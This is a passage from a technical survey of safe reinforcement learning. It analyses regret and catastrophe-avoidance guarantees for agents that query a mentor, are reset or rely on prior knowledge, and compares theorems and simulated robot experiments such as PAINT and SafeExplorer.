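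Familiarity depends on the proposed action as well as the state. Suppose the mentor has turned left at the 3-metre mark and right at the 3.5-metre mark, and ε is 0.2 metres. If the agent proposes to turn left at 3.1 metres, it does so without asking, because the recorded left turn is 0.1 metres away. If it proposes to turn right there, it asks, because the nearest recorded right turn is 0.4 metres away.

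The record is empty at the start, so the agent always asks the mentor on the first step. In the two-door world, asking once is enough to get the agent to Heaven.

The familiarity test limits the harm from each mistake. If the agent copies an action from a state at most ε away, local generalization limits the added risk to Lε. The random queries limit the number of mistakes, because they let the agent learn which candidate matches the mentor.

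The agent needs both the familiarity test and random queries. Suppose L = 1, ε = 0.001 and the run lasts a million steps. An agent that used only the familiarity test might be slightly wrong on half the steps, and the added risks could then sum to 500, which makes catastrophe practically certain. If random queries limit the mistakes to 32, the sum is only 0.032.

### Three reductions

Plaut and colleagues prove their result in three steps, called reductions. Each shows that an algorithm for one problem also works for a harder one, sometimes after modification.

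The first reduction starts from a learner that sees the correct action after every step and makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps. If it instead sees the correct action on only about k randomly chosen steps out of T, it makes at most (T/k)·R(k) mistakes in the whole run, because the random steps are a fair sample. For example, ten mistakes in a sample of 31,600 steps correspond to about 316 in a million.

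Because the mentor's policy belongs to the known class, some policy in the class predicts the mentor perfectly. R(k) is therefore at most d if the class has Littlestone dimension d, or of order d·log k + 1/σ if the class has VC dimension d and the adversary is σ-smooth. Without such a policy, typical bounds are of order √k, which Plaut and colleagues say is too weak for their final result.

The second reduction adds the familiarity test, which turns a bound on the number of mistakes into a bound on the added risk of catastrophe. If there are at most R mistakes and each adds at most Lε to the risk, together they add at most LεR.

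The test also causes extra queries, so the proof must limit their number. Some occur when the agent's proposal was wrong, and the bound on mistakes covers these. In the rest, the proposal was right, and the agent asked only because it had no nearby record of that action. For each action, the states where this happens must all be more than ε apart, so a bounded space can contain only a limited number of them. If the states are positions between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.001, there can be about a thousand for each action. In n dimensions, the number grows as (D/ε)ⁿ, where D is the largest distance between any two states the agent has visited.

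The third reduction goes from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in an MDP. It shows that any agent with subconstant regret in the catastrophe problem also has sublinear regret in the MDP, with no change to the algorithm.

### State-based and action-based regret

The proof of the third reduction splits regret into two parts. Let s_t be the agent's state at step t, and let s_t^m be the mentor's state at step t in a separate run from the same start. Then regret is the sum of

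- **state-based regret**, E[sum of r(s_t^m, π^m(s_t^m)) − sum of r(s_t, π^m(s_t))], which compares the mentor's states with the agent's, assuming the mentor's action in both, and
- **action-based regret**, E[sum of r(s_t, π^m(s_t)) − sum of r(s_t, a_t)], which compares the mentor's actions with the agent's in the agent's own states.

Suppose an agent in the two-door world enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven. The agent's state-based regret is T − 1, but its action-based regret is zero, because once it is in Hell, the mentor's actions would earn no more than the agent's own. Action-based regret alone would therefore have the same flaw as the γ-regret of Liu and Su.

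The action-based part is at most the number of mistakes, because the agent loses reward only on steps where it makes a mistake, and it loses at most 1 point on each.

For the state-based part, Plaut and colleagues reuse the guarantee about catastrophe. They take any set of states, such as all positions on the north side of town, and define the payoff μ_t as the probability that the robot's next state is in that set. This payoff is unrelated to catastrophe, but the guarantee applies to every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. It applies to all of them at once because the agent never observes payoffs, so its behavior can't depend on them.

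Therefore, at every step, the agent's probability of being in any given set of states is at most R₂ below the mentor's, where R₂ is the bound on total added risk. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, being in different states from the mentor lowers the agent's expected reward by at most R₂ per step, or T·R₂ over a run of T steps. If R₂ is subconstant in T, this total is sublinear in T.

This also shows that "avoiding catastrophe" has to mean more than not crashing for the reduction to work, since an agent that never crashes may still earn no reward. The agent here stays close to the mentor's whole distribution of states, so it reaches good states about as often as the mentor does.

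### The guarantee for multichain MDPs

Theorem 10 of the 2026 paper combines these steps. It assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class, with either Littlestone dimension d, or VC dimension d and σ-smooth transitions. The transition probabilities must satisfy local generalization, but the rewards need not. There are no resets, and errors may be permanent. The agent's regret against the mentor is then at most of order

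L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d·log T + 1/σ),

and its expected number of queries is at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]).

In the Littlestone case, the terms with σ disappear. Both bounds are sublinear in T if the other quantities stay fixed. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states.

The settings behind the theorem are k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). For a run of a million steps, leaving out constants and all other factors, they give:

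| Dimensions n | Threshold ε | Mistakes | Total added risk | Regret, and also queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32 | 0.03 | 31,600 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.53 | 534,000 |

The agent asks the mentor on about 3% of steps in one dimension and on more than half in ten dimensions. Covering a ten-dimensional space with recorded answers takes so many queries that the agent has to use a coarse threshold, which means each mistake can be serious.

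The omitted factors make the guarantee even weaker. The logarithm of a million is about 14, so even with d = 1 and L = 1, the regret bound in one dimension is about 437,000 points out of a million. With the remaining constants also set to 1 and the σ term left out, the bound falls below T only after about 5,500 steps in one dimension, 24 million in two dimensions and 10⁴⁴ in ten dimensions.

The query bound also depends on D, which measures how far the agent travels. A robot that stays in one town eventually has a recorded answer near every point. If it keeps driving into new territory, D grows in proportion to T and the bound exceeds T, so the theorem doesn't rule out the robot asking on every step.

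The condition on transitions is also strict. Plaut and colleagues measure the difference between two distributions over next states by total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of states. Suppose the robot's movements are exact, and in some state one action takes it to 2 metres and another to 2.01 metres. The total variation between the results is 1, the maximum, although the positions are almost the same. When movements are exact, the mentor can therefore switch between actions with different results only between states at least 1/L apart. Random disturbances make the condition easier to meet because they spread out the results so that they overlap.

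σ-smoothness also requires randomness, since it limits how precisely any action can determine the next state. With a uniform baseline, a region that the agent can never leave must make up at least a fraction σ of the whole space, because an agent inside it stays there with probability 1. The Littlestone case has no such restriction, but it excludes even simple classes such as threshold policies.

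The 2024 paper has a separate algorithm for threshold policies against an unrestricted adversary. It divides the road into short stretches, asks the mentor once in each, and reuses the answer. If the agent uses one stretch too often, the algorithm splits that stretch in half and asks again. For a million steps on a road of length 1, with L = 1 and initial stretches of length T^(−3/4), the agent makes at most about 158,000 queries and adds at most 0.004 to the risk of catastrophe. The adversary can still force many mistakes, but they happen on ever shorter stretches, so each does less harm. This problem is therefore solvable with a mentor and local generalization, although ordinary online learning of the same class is impossible.

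### The same exponent without a mentor

In *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ortner and Ryabko (2013) obtain the same exponent without a mentor by assuming recoverability. Their agent also faces infinitely many states. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities change gradually from one state to the next, and that the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting state.

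Their algorithm, UCCRL, extends UCRL2. It divides the states, here the numbers from 0 to 1, into m equal intervals, pools all observations from the same interval, and plans optimistically. If H is an upper bound on the bias span and A is the number of actions, its regret is at most of order

m·H·√(A·T·log T) + H·L·T/m.

The first term comes from learning about every interval, and the second comes from treating different states in an interval as if they were the same. With m = T^(1/4), which is about 32 intervals for a million steps, both terms grow as T^(3/4) up to a logarithmic factor. In n dimensions the exponent is (2n+1)/(2n+2). Ortner and Ryabko also prove a lower bound of order √(HAT), so a large gap remains between their upper and lower bounds.

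| | Ortner and Ryabko | Plaut and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent errors | Excluded | Allowed |
| Help | None | A mentor |
| Regret compares the agent with | The best policy | The mentor |
| Agent observes rewards | Yes | No |
| Agent must know L | Yes, for this exponent | No |

If L is unknown, Ortner and Ryabko's method still works, but the exponent in its one-dimensional regret bound rises from 3/4 to 4/5. Their recoverability assumption, like the others, fails in the two-door world.

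The comparison suggests that a mentor can replace recoverability without slowing learning much, but this requires many queries and a weaker reference policy. The exact match of the exponents is less important because it depends on the settings that Plaut and colleagues chose. Substituting k = T^(2n/(2n+1)) and ε = T^(−2/(2n+1)) into their general bounds gives an exponent of 2n/(2n+1) for both regret and queries. In one dimension, this is 2/3 instead of 3/4, but in ten dimensions the exponent hardly changes. The more important similarity is that both approaches need an amount of experience that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

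### Detecting unfamiliar states

The agent has to measure exactly how far its current state is from the recorded ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. They defend the assumption by arguing that the agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant record, not L or an explicit encoding of states. They consider this distance easier to obtain than a suitable encoding.

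The assumption still requires a suitable distance measure, which may not be the obvious one. If cancer risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, spots of 2.9 and 3.1 mm are close in size but need different treatment. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would represent these cases as dissimilar. This preserves the assumption in principle, but the agent must then know which small differences matter, which is arguably prior knowledge. In their 2024 paper, they acknowledge that nobody knows whether standard detection methods measure distance in a way that satisfies local generalization.

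Some measurement errors are harmless. If the agent underestimates every distance by a factor of two, the effect is the same as doubling L, and the bounds keep their form. A detector that is usually accurate but occasionally mistakes a completely new hazard for a familiar scene is much more dangerous. The agent then acts without asking in a state where it needs the mentor, and the theorem does not limit the damage.

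### What the agent must know about its mentor

The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, an assumption Plaut and colleagues call standard but limiting. The mentor's action must therefore be a fixed function of the state the agent observes. A human driver doesn't meet this requirement if they brake because of a sound the agent can't hear, or react differently when tired.

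Even a suitable policy class can be impractical to use, because the list of candidate policies may have up to (41T)^d entries, where T is the number of steps and d is the VC dimension. For a million steps, this is 41 million entries if d is 1 and about 10³⁸ if d is 5. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and point to existing methods that avoid writing out such lists.

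The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor's performance. If the mentor takes a long detour with every parcel, an agent that takes the same detour has no regret. The agent can't discover the shorter route because it doesn't observe rewards, whereas Kosoy's agent can work out a better policy from the actions its mentor considers safe.

Plaut and colleagues reply that their definition is more general than the usual one, because the mentor may be optimal. This is true, but an optimal mentor is hard to find for the tasks where people most want an agent to surpass them. The limitation matters less for avoiding catastrophe, because matching a mentor who is almost always safe already achieves most of what a designer wants.

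### How often the mentor has to answer

The mentor must be available at every step and must answer before the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues have in mind settings where a person already works alongside the system, such as a surgeon who oversees a surgical robot or a backup driver in an autonomous car. For a car that makes ten decisions per second, a million steps take about 28 hours. Even in one dimension, 31,600 queries in that time would average about one every three seconds.

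The query rate falls slowly as the planned length of the run increases. In one dimension it is T^(−1/4), so a run has to be 10,000 times as long for the rate to fall to a tenth. In ten dimensions it is T^(−1/22), and the run has to be 10²² times as long for the same reduction. Plaut and colleagues concede that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when the number of dimensions is large.

They propose giving the agent recorded examples before it starts, so that it would not have to ask the mentor about every part of the space. This could help considerably if the examples include the rare and dangerous situations. But records of ordinary driving, for example, mostly show ordinary roads, so the agent would still have to ask about everything else.

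Becoming self-sufficient during a single run is harder than the query bound suggests. The agent asks about unfamiliar states less often as its record fills up, but it makes random queries at the same rate, k/T, throughout. Plaut and colleagues note that a standard "doubling trick" removes the need to know T. The agent runs the algorithm in phases, each twice as long as the last and with new settings, so its query rate falls from phase to phase.

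However, this trick can't preserve subconstant regret. The risk the agent takes in the first phase stays the same however long it continues afterwards, so the total can't go to zero. The total can still be small if the first phase is long. In one dimension, ignoring a slowly growing logarithm, the bounds for all later phases add up to about five times the bound for the first. The designer therefore still has to decide at the start how cautious the agent should be.

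The agent in this model also learns nothing from near misses, which can teach people caution without a mentor. For example, someone who gets serious but not fatal food poisoning is more careful about food afterwards. Plaut and colleagues name learning from such experiences as future work. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that abstains instead of asking, because providing a human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical as the number of systems grows.

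## Where the categories overlap and whether they are complete

Plaut and colleagues use their three categories to sort existing theorems and don't try to prove that no fourth is possible. The two-door world suggests an argument that the list is nearly complete. The argument below is a reconstruction and does not appear in their paper.

### An argument for three categories

1. If two worlds look the same to an agent but require opposite actions, the agent cannot do well in both unless it gets information about an action it has never tried.
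2. It can have this information before it starts learning, which is prior knowledge, or get it while it learns.
3. While it learns, it can get the information from someone else, which is help, or from its own actions.
4. If it learns what an action does by taking it, it will sometimes make the mistake it wanted to avoid. It must then be able to recover from that mistake.
5. If none of these is available, the designer has to change the goal.

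Steps 2 and 3 leave little room for another source of information, because information must arrive either before or during learning, and either from the agent's own actions or from elsewhere. "Help" is too narrow a name for everything that comes from elsewhere, and "outside information" would be more accurate. For example, a robot that sees another robot fall down a lift shaft learns something about the shaft, although it asked nobody and nobody meant to teach it.

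Step 4 has a larger gap, because an agent can also learn about one action by taking another. The robot on the sloping track learned about the ground ahead by measuring the ground under its wheels, but it had to know in advance how quickly the slope could change. Such methods therefore combine prior knowledge with safe experience.

The designer can change the goal by adopting an easier benchmark, such as the best performance still possible from the agent's current state, or by accepting the risk. A Bayes-optimal agent accepts the risk and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under its prior.

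Suppose such an agent has 1,000 steps and a bench that gives 0.5 points per step, and believes with probability 0.51 that the left door leads to Heaven. Staying on the bench earns 500 points. Opening the left door earns 999 points with probability 0.51, or about 509 on average. The agent therefore opens the door, accepting a 49% chance of Hell for an expected gain of about nine points. This choice is optimal given the agent's beliefs, but that doesn't protect the agent if the left door leads to Hell.

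### Resets that the agent has to request

Many methods fit more than one category. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) study robots that can get stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table. The robot can request a reset at any time, and a person then puts everything back. The method relies on both recoverability, because the error can be undone, and help, because the robot can't undo it alone.

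A state counts as reversible in their model if it belongs to the same connected part of the world as the starting states. The robot doesn't know which states are reversible, so the person also labels some of the states it has visited. Every state after an irreversible one in a run is also irreversible, so every state before a reversible one is reversible. The person can therefore label the middle state of a run, skip the half whose labels now follow, and repeat with the other half. About 15 labels are enough for a run of 25,000 steps.

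The algorithm, PAINT, uses the labels in two ways. It gives irreversible states a lower reward than any the environment offers, so the robot learns to avoid them. It also trains a classifier to recognise these states, and the robot requests a reset when the classifier's estimated probability that the robot's state is reversible falls below 0.5.

PAINT needed 80 resets on a simulated mug-placing task and 124 on a simulated peg-insertion task, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. The other methods that could request resets needed far more. In a maze, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states, while the safe-learning methods in the comparison needed a label for every state.

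The theorem about PAINT concerns the policy it eventually learns. If the classifier's error is at most δ in every state, that policy's discounted reward falls short of the optimum by at most

2δ(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1 − γ)²,

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards and ε is the extra penalty for irreversible states. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an error of 1% gives a bound of 220 points, although the agent can't earn more than 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 points, the error must be below 0.05% everywhere.

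Xie and colleagues' method, PAINT, belongs mainly with recoverability, even though the paper's title is about asking for help, because a person who performs resets can only repair an error after it happens. Plaut and colleagues instead assume a mentor who answers before the agent acts and can therefore prevent the error. Xie and colleagues say that the robot will inevitably enter some irreversible states while it explores, and PAINT can even make it act randomly for a while after requesting a reset, to collect more examples of those states. This is sensible if the worst outcome is minor, such as a mug falling on the floor.

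### Simulators and trial runs

*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) calls access to an MDP "reversible" if an algorithm can ask about any state and action in any order. Access is "irreversible" if the algorithm has to continue from the state it has just reached or go back to a starting state. These terms describe how the algorithm can query the MDP, not whether the events in it can be undone. A simulator can therefore give reversible access to a fatal crash, which lets an agent try the crash without real consequences.

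A query can return either a full list of the possible next states and their probabilities or a single random outcome. The full list is more informative, but Moerland and colleagues note that it is usually the hardest kind of access to obtain, while the real world provides irreversible access automatically. In the two-door world, a single random outcome for either door is enough.

A simulator fits all three categories. If it is built before the agent starts, it gives the agent prior knowledge. If the agent requests trial runs while acting, as in the work of Maillard and colleagues, the simulator is a form of help. Every error made inside the simulator is also recoverable. The method can fail in three corresponding ways: the engineer may have modelled the world wrongly, a trial may not be available when the agent needs it, or the "trial" may do real harm.

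### A mentor as a safe policy

A safe mentor resembles a known safe policy because both give the agent a safe way to act, and the same source could be both. Krasowski and colleagues mention that when a program replaces a dangerous action, the safe replacement could come from human feedback.

Assuming a safe policy differs from assuming a mentor in what the agent has at the start. The agent can run a safe policy stored in its memory in any state, but it has access to a mentor's policy only through queries, each of which reveals the action for one state and takes up someone's time. If the number of queries didn't matter, an agent could match the mentor exactly by asking at every step, and a theorem about regret against the mentor would be trivial.

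A fallback policy also has to be as safe as the designer believes. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated walking robot with poor recovery controllers had roughly three times as many falls as one using an ordinary learning algorithm without them.

### A safe policy together with resets

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy, which an engineer can obtain from recorded data or a simulator. Its algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a running total of the cost in each episode. Before each new action, it adds a high estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the cautious policy from then on. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action; otherwise it follows the cautious policy.

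Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. If the high estimate for a new action is 5, the sum is 9 and the agent may take it. If the agent knows less about the action and the estimate is 7, the sum is 11 and the agent switches to the cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this rule keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode. They also bound the agent's total regret.

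The theorem needs the cautious policy, known limits on how quickly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and a reset after each episode. The resets matter because the rule discounts future costs. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 1,000 counts for only about 0.004% of a crash at the start. Without resets, an agent that had not used up its cost limit would eventually be free to take almost any action. Prior knowledge keeps the agent safe within an episode, but the guarantee is meaningful over a long working life only if the agent is reset.

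### Learning which actions are irreversible

An agent might avoid traps by learning to recognise irreversible actions in general. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the state where the agent took the action.

Whether an action can be undone is hard to calculate, so one method trains a neural network on an easier task. Given two observations from the same run in random order, the network predicts which came first. If a vase is whole in one observation and broken in the other, the order is clear. If the observations show a robot at two different street corners, either could have come first. The agent treats an action as irreversible if the network assigns a high probability to one order of the states before and after it.

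Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the probability of seeing the two states in reverse order is at least half the probability that the current policy returns. If the reverse-order probability is close to zero, then, this policy hardly ever returns. It is harder to conclude that *no* policy could return, because even if some policy is certain to undo the action within K steps, and the agent takes every action with probability above ρ in every state, the theorem guarantees only a reverse-order probability of at least ρᴷ/2.

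This bound shrinks quickly as the number of steps needed to undo an action grows. For an agent that chooses at random among four actions, it is about 0.8% if undoing the action takes three steps. One example in the paper is a push in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, that takes at least 17 moves to undo. The bound is then about 3 in 100 billion, too small to distinguish such a push from a permanent one in practice. The trained network still identified irreversible moves in Sokoban accurately, which the theorem alone does not explain.

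The method was also tested on balancing a pole on a moving cart. An agent that acted at random, but rejected actions the network rated as hard to reverse, seemed able to keep the pole up indefinitely, though the test stopped at 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. However, the network had learned from random runs that lasted 20 steps on average, so its training data included many falls. The agent's prior knowledge therefore came from errors that a simulator could undo.

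The network has no examples of an untried action, so it must rely on similar cases. The threshold for rejecting an action is also hard to choose, and Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that a poor choice may let irreversible actions through or stop the agent from learning its task.

Even knowing exactly which actions are reversible would not solve the two-door problem. Heaven and Hell are both irreversible, so an agent that refused every irreversible action would choose neither door. PAINT has the same limitation, since it would penalise entering Heaven because the agent could not return to the doors. Xie and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the best policy stays among reversible states.

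### Offline data

Recorded data count as prior knowledge when learning starts, but someone had to collect them. If they come from a mentor at work, the agent gets the mentor's help in advance. If they come from earlier robots that crashed, the trial and error still happened, but before the agent started learning.

An agent can ask a mentor about situations that recorded demonstrations don't cover. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent trained on demonstrations may later reach a state that none of them covers. Exploring further may then be dangerous, and they suggest asking a teacher for advice in such states.

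Offline data can support a guarantee if the designer knows how far the resulting model may be from the truth. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known bound B on this difference. Its theorem holds whether the model came from data or a simulator. The algorithm samples many possible versions of the world and looks for a policy that is safe in all of them. That policy will also be safe in the real world if at least one of the sampled versions is close enough to it.

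The number of versions it needs depends heavily on B. For a world with four state dimensions and a 95% chance that one version is close enough, their formula requires at least 21 versions if B is 1, about 9,000 if B is 2, and about 200 million if B is 3. These figures omit a term that would increase them. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer versions were enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover those smaller numbers.

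### Whether similarity counts as prior knowledge

Plaut and colleagues' agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's policy, can measure distances between states, and relies on local generalization, although they write that it begins with no prior knowledge.

The two-door world shows the difference between these kinds of knowledge. The agent can't tell which door leads to Heaven from a policy class that contains both "go left" and "go right", or from a way of measuring distance. Without the mentor, its expected regret would still be at least (T − 1)/2 in one of the worlds. In this sense, Plaut and colleagues are right that the agent has no prior knowledge of which actions are dangerous.

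But "no prior knowledge" is too strong a description, because the agent does know in advance how to use an answer, and this reduces the help it needs. A robot that must pass 1,000 two-door forks in a row never has to ask the mentor for help if it knows the mentor's whole policy. If it knows only that the mentor follows one of eight policies, it can ask whenever the remaining candidates disagree. Each answer rules out at least one candidate, so the robot asks at most seven times and never guesses. If the mentor might follow any policy at all, the robot has to ask at every fork. A smaller policy class therefore means more prior knowledge.

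Similarity also appears in every category. Ortner and Ryabko combine it with recoverability, Turchetta and colleagues with a known safe region, and Plaut and colleagues with a mentor. It is better to treat similarity as a separate assumption, because it describes how far information spreads, while the three categories describe where the information comes from.

Asking for help in unfamiliar states is a much older idea than the regret bounds. García and Fernández describe a 1998 method by Hailu and Sommer in which a robot calls its teacher when a new state is too far from anything it has stored. In their own algorithm from 2011 and 2012, PI-SRL, the agent follows its teacher when the nearest stored state is beyond a fixed distance. They later concluded that waiting until then could be too late to prevent damage, and replaced the fixed distance with a probability of following the teacher that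 rises gradually as the distance grows.

### Whether help is a form of prior knowledge

Kosoy concludes that traps call for prior knowledge, which implies a different way to divide the subject. A designer can supply this knowledge through a formal specification or through a human, so a mentor is one way to provide prior knowledge rather than an alternative to it.

A mentor's answer helps only if the agent already has reason to trust the mentor. Suppose the agent asks which door to take and the mentor answers "left". If the agent also considers it possible that the mentor always points to Hell, the answer fits both World A with a good mentor and World B with a bad one. The agent observes the same thing in both, so the two-door argument applies again, and the agent's expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in one of them. In Kosoy's theorem, every hypothesis includes the assumption that the mentor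 can be trusted.

But the same reasoning applies to recoverability, because an agent that relies on resets also needs someone to know in advance that the resets will work. If "prior knowledge" includes everything the designer must know for the theorem to apply, it covers every assumption in every category. Claiming that escaping traps requires prior knowledge then amounts to little more than claiming that the theorem needs assumptions.

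Kosoy's view is therefore correct about the logic, but the three-way classification is more useful to someone building an agent. An engineer who relies on prior knowledge has to express it before the agent starts, whereas one who relies on a mentor has to keep that person available. Prior knowledge can be hard to express. A surgeon, for example, may know that an incision is dangerous without being able to state a rule, and Kosoy similarly notes that human knowledge is often partly intuitive and difficult to formalise.

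### Other ways to sort the methods

García and Fernández sort methods by what the designer changes in an ordinary learning algorithm. One group changes what the agent optimises, for example by adding a constraint or maximising the worst outcome. The other changes how the agent explores, using external knowledge or a measure of risk. They place teacher advice under external knowledge, which agrees with Kosoy.

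One of their examples, taken from Heger, shows how a new optimisation criterion can change which policy an agent prefers. If we ignore a small term that both policies share, the first earns 311 points on average but only 44 in the worst case, while the second always earns 310. An ordinary agent prefers the first policy. An agent that maximises its worst case prefers the second, giving up one point on average to avoid the risk of earning only 44.

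This calculation requires the agent to know the possible outcomes. In the original two-door world, both doors have a worst case of zero, so the new criterion gives no reason to prefer either. García and Fernández observe that with most methods of this kind, the agent repeatedly visits dangerous situations until it learns which to avoid. Their classification is useful for comparing algorithms, but it puts methods that are given the dangers in advance in the same category as methods that discover them by making mistakes.

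Krasowski and colleagues classify methods both by how they alter unsafe actions and by the strength of their guarantee. With soft constraints, the agent may behave unsafely during training but usually becomes safer later. Probabilistic guarantees allow occasional failures, and hard guarantees allow none. Grouping methods by guarantee complements grouping them by where their information comes from. Prior knowledge, for instance, can support a hard guarantee if the designer has a complete model of the danger, but often only a probabilistic one if the agent must estimate the danger from noisy measurements.

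Liaw and Plaut discuss recoverable errors separately and divide safe exploration into full prior knowledge, a safe fallback and asking for help. The three-part classification, of which Plaut is also an author, combines the first two. Separating them is an improvement because an agent that knows the full safety rule can avoid Hell and go straight to Heaven, whereas a safe fallback, such as a bench in front of the doors, lets it avoid Hell but leaves its worst-case regret almost unchanged.

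Liaw and Plaut also point out that a model can represent safety as a constraint separate from reward, or include it in the reward through traps and enormous losses. The choice affects what a theorem guarantees, but either way the agent needs information about actions it hasn't tried.

### The assumptions compared

| Assumption | Who supplies the information | When | Benchmark | Guarantee | Typical failure |
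|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state is reachable (Jaksch and colleagues) | The agent, by trial and error | During learning | Best long-run average reward | Sublinear regret | An error takes longer to undo than the run lasts |
| Scheduled resets (Azar and colleagues) | The agent, by trial and error | During learning | Best policy in each episode | Sublinear regret | The reset does not undo all the harm |
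| Resets on request (Xie and colleagues) | The agent, and a person who labels states | During learning, after errors | Best policy, which must stay among reversible states | Near-optimal final policy if the classifier is accurate | The agent does not notice that it is stuck |
| Softer benchmark (He and colleagues) | The agent, by trial and error | During learning | Best policy from the agent's current state | Sublinear sum of shortfalls | An agent in Hell counts as successful |
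| Accepted risk (Bayes-optimal agent) | Whoever chooses the prior | Before learning | Every other policy, averaged over the prior | Highest expected reward under the prior | The prior is wrong, or the gamble fails |
| Complete safety rule (Oh and colleagues) | The designer | Before learning | Best safe policy | No failures, and a near-optimal final policy | The rule omits a danger |
| Safe policy with slack, and resets (Liu and colleagues) | The designer, then the agent's trials | Before and during learning | Best safe policy | Expected cost within the limit, and sublinear regret | The limit is zero, or the policy is not safe |
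| Safe region and gradual change (Turchetta and colleagues) | The designer, then the agent's measurements | Before and during learning | Everything an algorithm could certify from the same start | Probably no unsafe states, and full exploration of that region | Danger changes faster than the designer assumed |
| Option to abstain, and gradual change (Liaw and Plaut) | The designer, then the agent's trials | Before and during learning | Better choice for each input | Sublinear regret | Too many inputs are unfamiliar |
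| Trial runs on request (Maillard and colleagues) | A helper or simulator | During learning | Best policy | Active regret of order √T if γ\* is small | A trial run does real harm |
| Mentor and a finite list of worlds (Kosoy) | The designer and the mentor | Before and during learning | Best policy from the start | Low regret and few delegations | The list omits the true world, or the mentor makes a fatal slip |
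| Mentor and pessimism (Cohen and Hutter) | The prior and the mentor | Before and during learning | The mentor, from the agent's current situation | Eventually the mentor's level, and probably no unprecedented event through the agent's own action | Nobody can carry out the exact calculation |
| Mentor and similarity (Plaut and colleagues) | The mentor, with a policy class and distance measure from the designer | Before and during learning | The mentor, from the start | Sublinear regret and sublinear queries | The agent mistakes a new hazard for a familiar state |

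## Whether the assumptions hold in experiments and for deployed AI agents

A proof can't show that a particular robot or program meets the theorem's assumptions. Experiments can partly test whether it does, but most run in simulators that return a fallen robot undamaged to its starting position. These simulators build in one of the assumptions, that the robot can recover from its mistakes.

### Robots with a recovery controller

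*SafeExplorer* gives a learning robot a recovery controller, which takes over whenever the robot leaves a region that engineers consider safe and steers it back to an upright position. The paper's main theorem shows how to improve the robot's own policy without bias when the recovery controller produced some of the data, but it doesn't limit the number of falls. The evidence about falls comes from simulations with ten training runs on each of three robots, which compare the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a recovery controller.

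| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery controller | PPO's falls divided by SafeExplorer's | The same, with recovery training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255 | 21.3 |
| Ant, a four-legged walker | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43 | 2.0 |
| Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21 | 2.8 |

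The last column matters because the recovery controller also falls while it learns. On Ant, these falls cancel most of the benefit. Several training runs can share one controller, and when 40 runs share it, the ratios rise again to 200, 29 and 18. But the controller's training starts from deliberately awkward positions and needs a reset after every attempt. The method therefore moves many of the falls to a phase where someone can undo them, and it still relies on falls being recoverable there.

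The recovery controller also serves as the known safe policy, and in the experiment it failed in about 0.2% of its interventions on HalfCheetah, 3% on Go1 and 9% on Ant. If failures are independent, a 9% failure rate means about a 60% chance of at least one fall in ten interventions. At the end of training, the Go1 robot still handed control to the recovery controller on about 5% of steps, so it would still need it after training.

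Poor recovery controllers can do more harm than good. On a fourth robot, Walker2D, they led to the threefold increase in falls mentioned earlier and stopped the robot from learning its task. The controllers' own training scores didn't predict this, but a separate test did. In that test, the robot starts in states from which it is about to fall, and the experimenter counts how often the controller saves it. *SafeExplorer* recommends running this test before any other training. Because the robot is almost certain to fall without a good controller, the test too needs a simulator or a protected rig.

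The same experiments included two algorithms that work alone and treat falls as a cost with a limit, as in a constrained MDP. One of them, CPO, had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. On Go1 it averaged 0.96, about 19 times the limit, and fell more than twice as often as PPO, which had no limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Liu and colleagues, because CPO has no zero-violation guarantee of the kind they proved, but it does show that an agent can exceed a limit that a designer has written into the problem.

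### An undo button in the simulator

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) describes an agent that can undo its last step. After each action, the agent compares the outcome (the reward plus the best value it expects from the new state) with its earlier estimate for that action. If the outcome is much worse, the agent returns to the previous state. It also keeps a running estimate of how often it gets back to a state within K steps of leaving it, and subtracts a penalty from the reward for actions after which it seldom gets back.

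In CliffWalking, a small grid world with a cliff along one edge, this method reduced the number of falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%. In a taxi-driving task, it reduced illegal actions by at least 99.9%. When Sorstkins and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, they found that the rollback accounted for most of the improvement.

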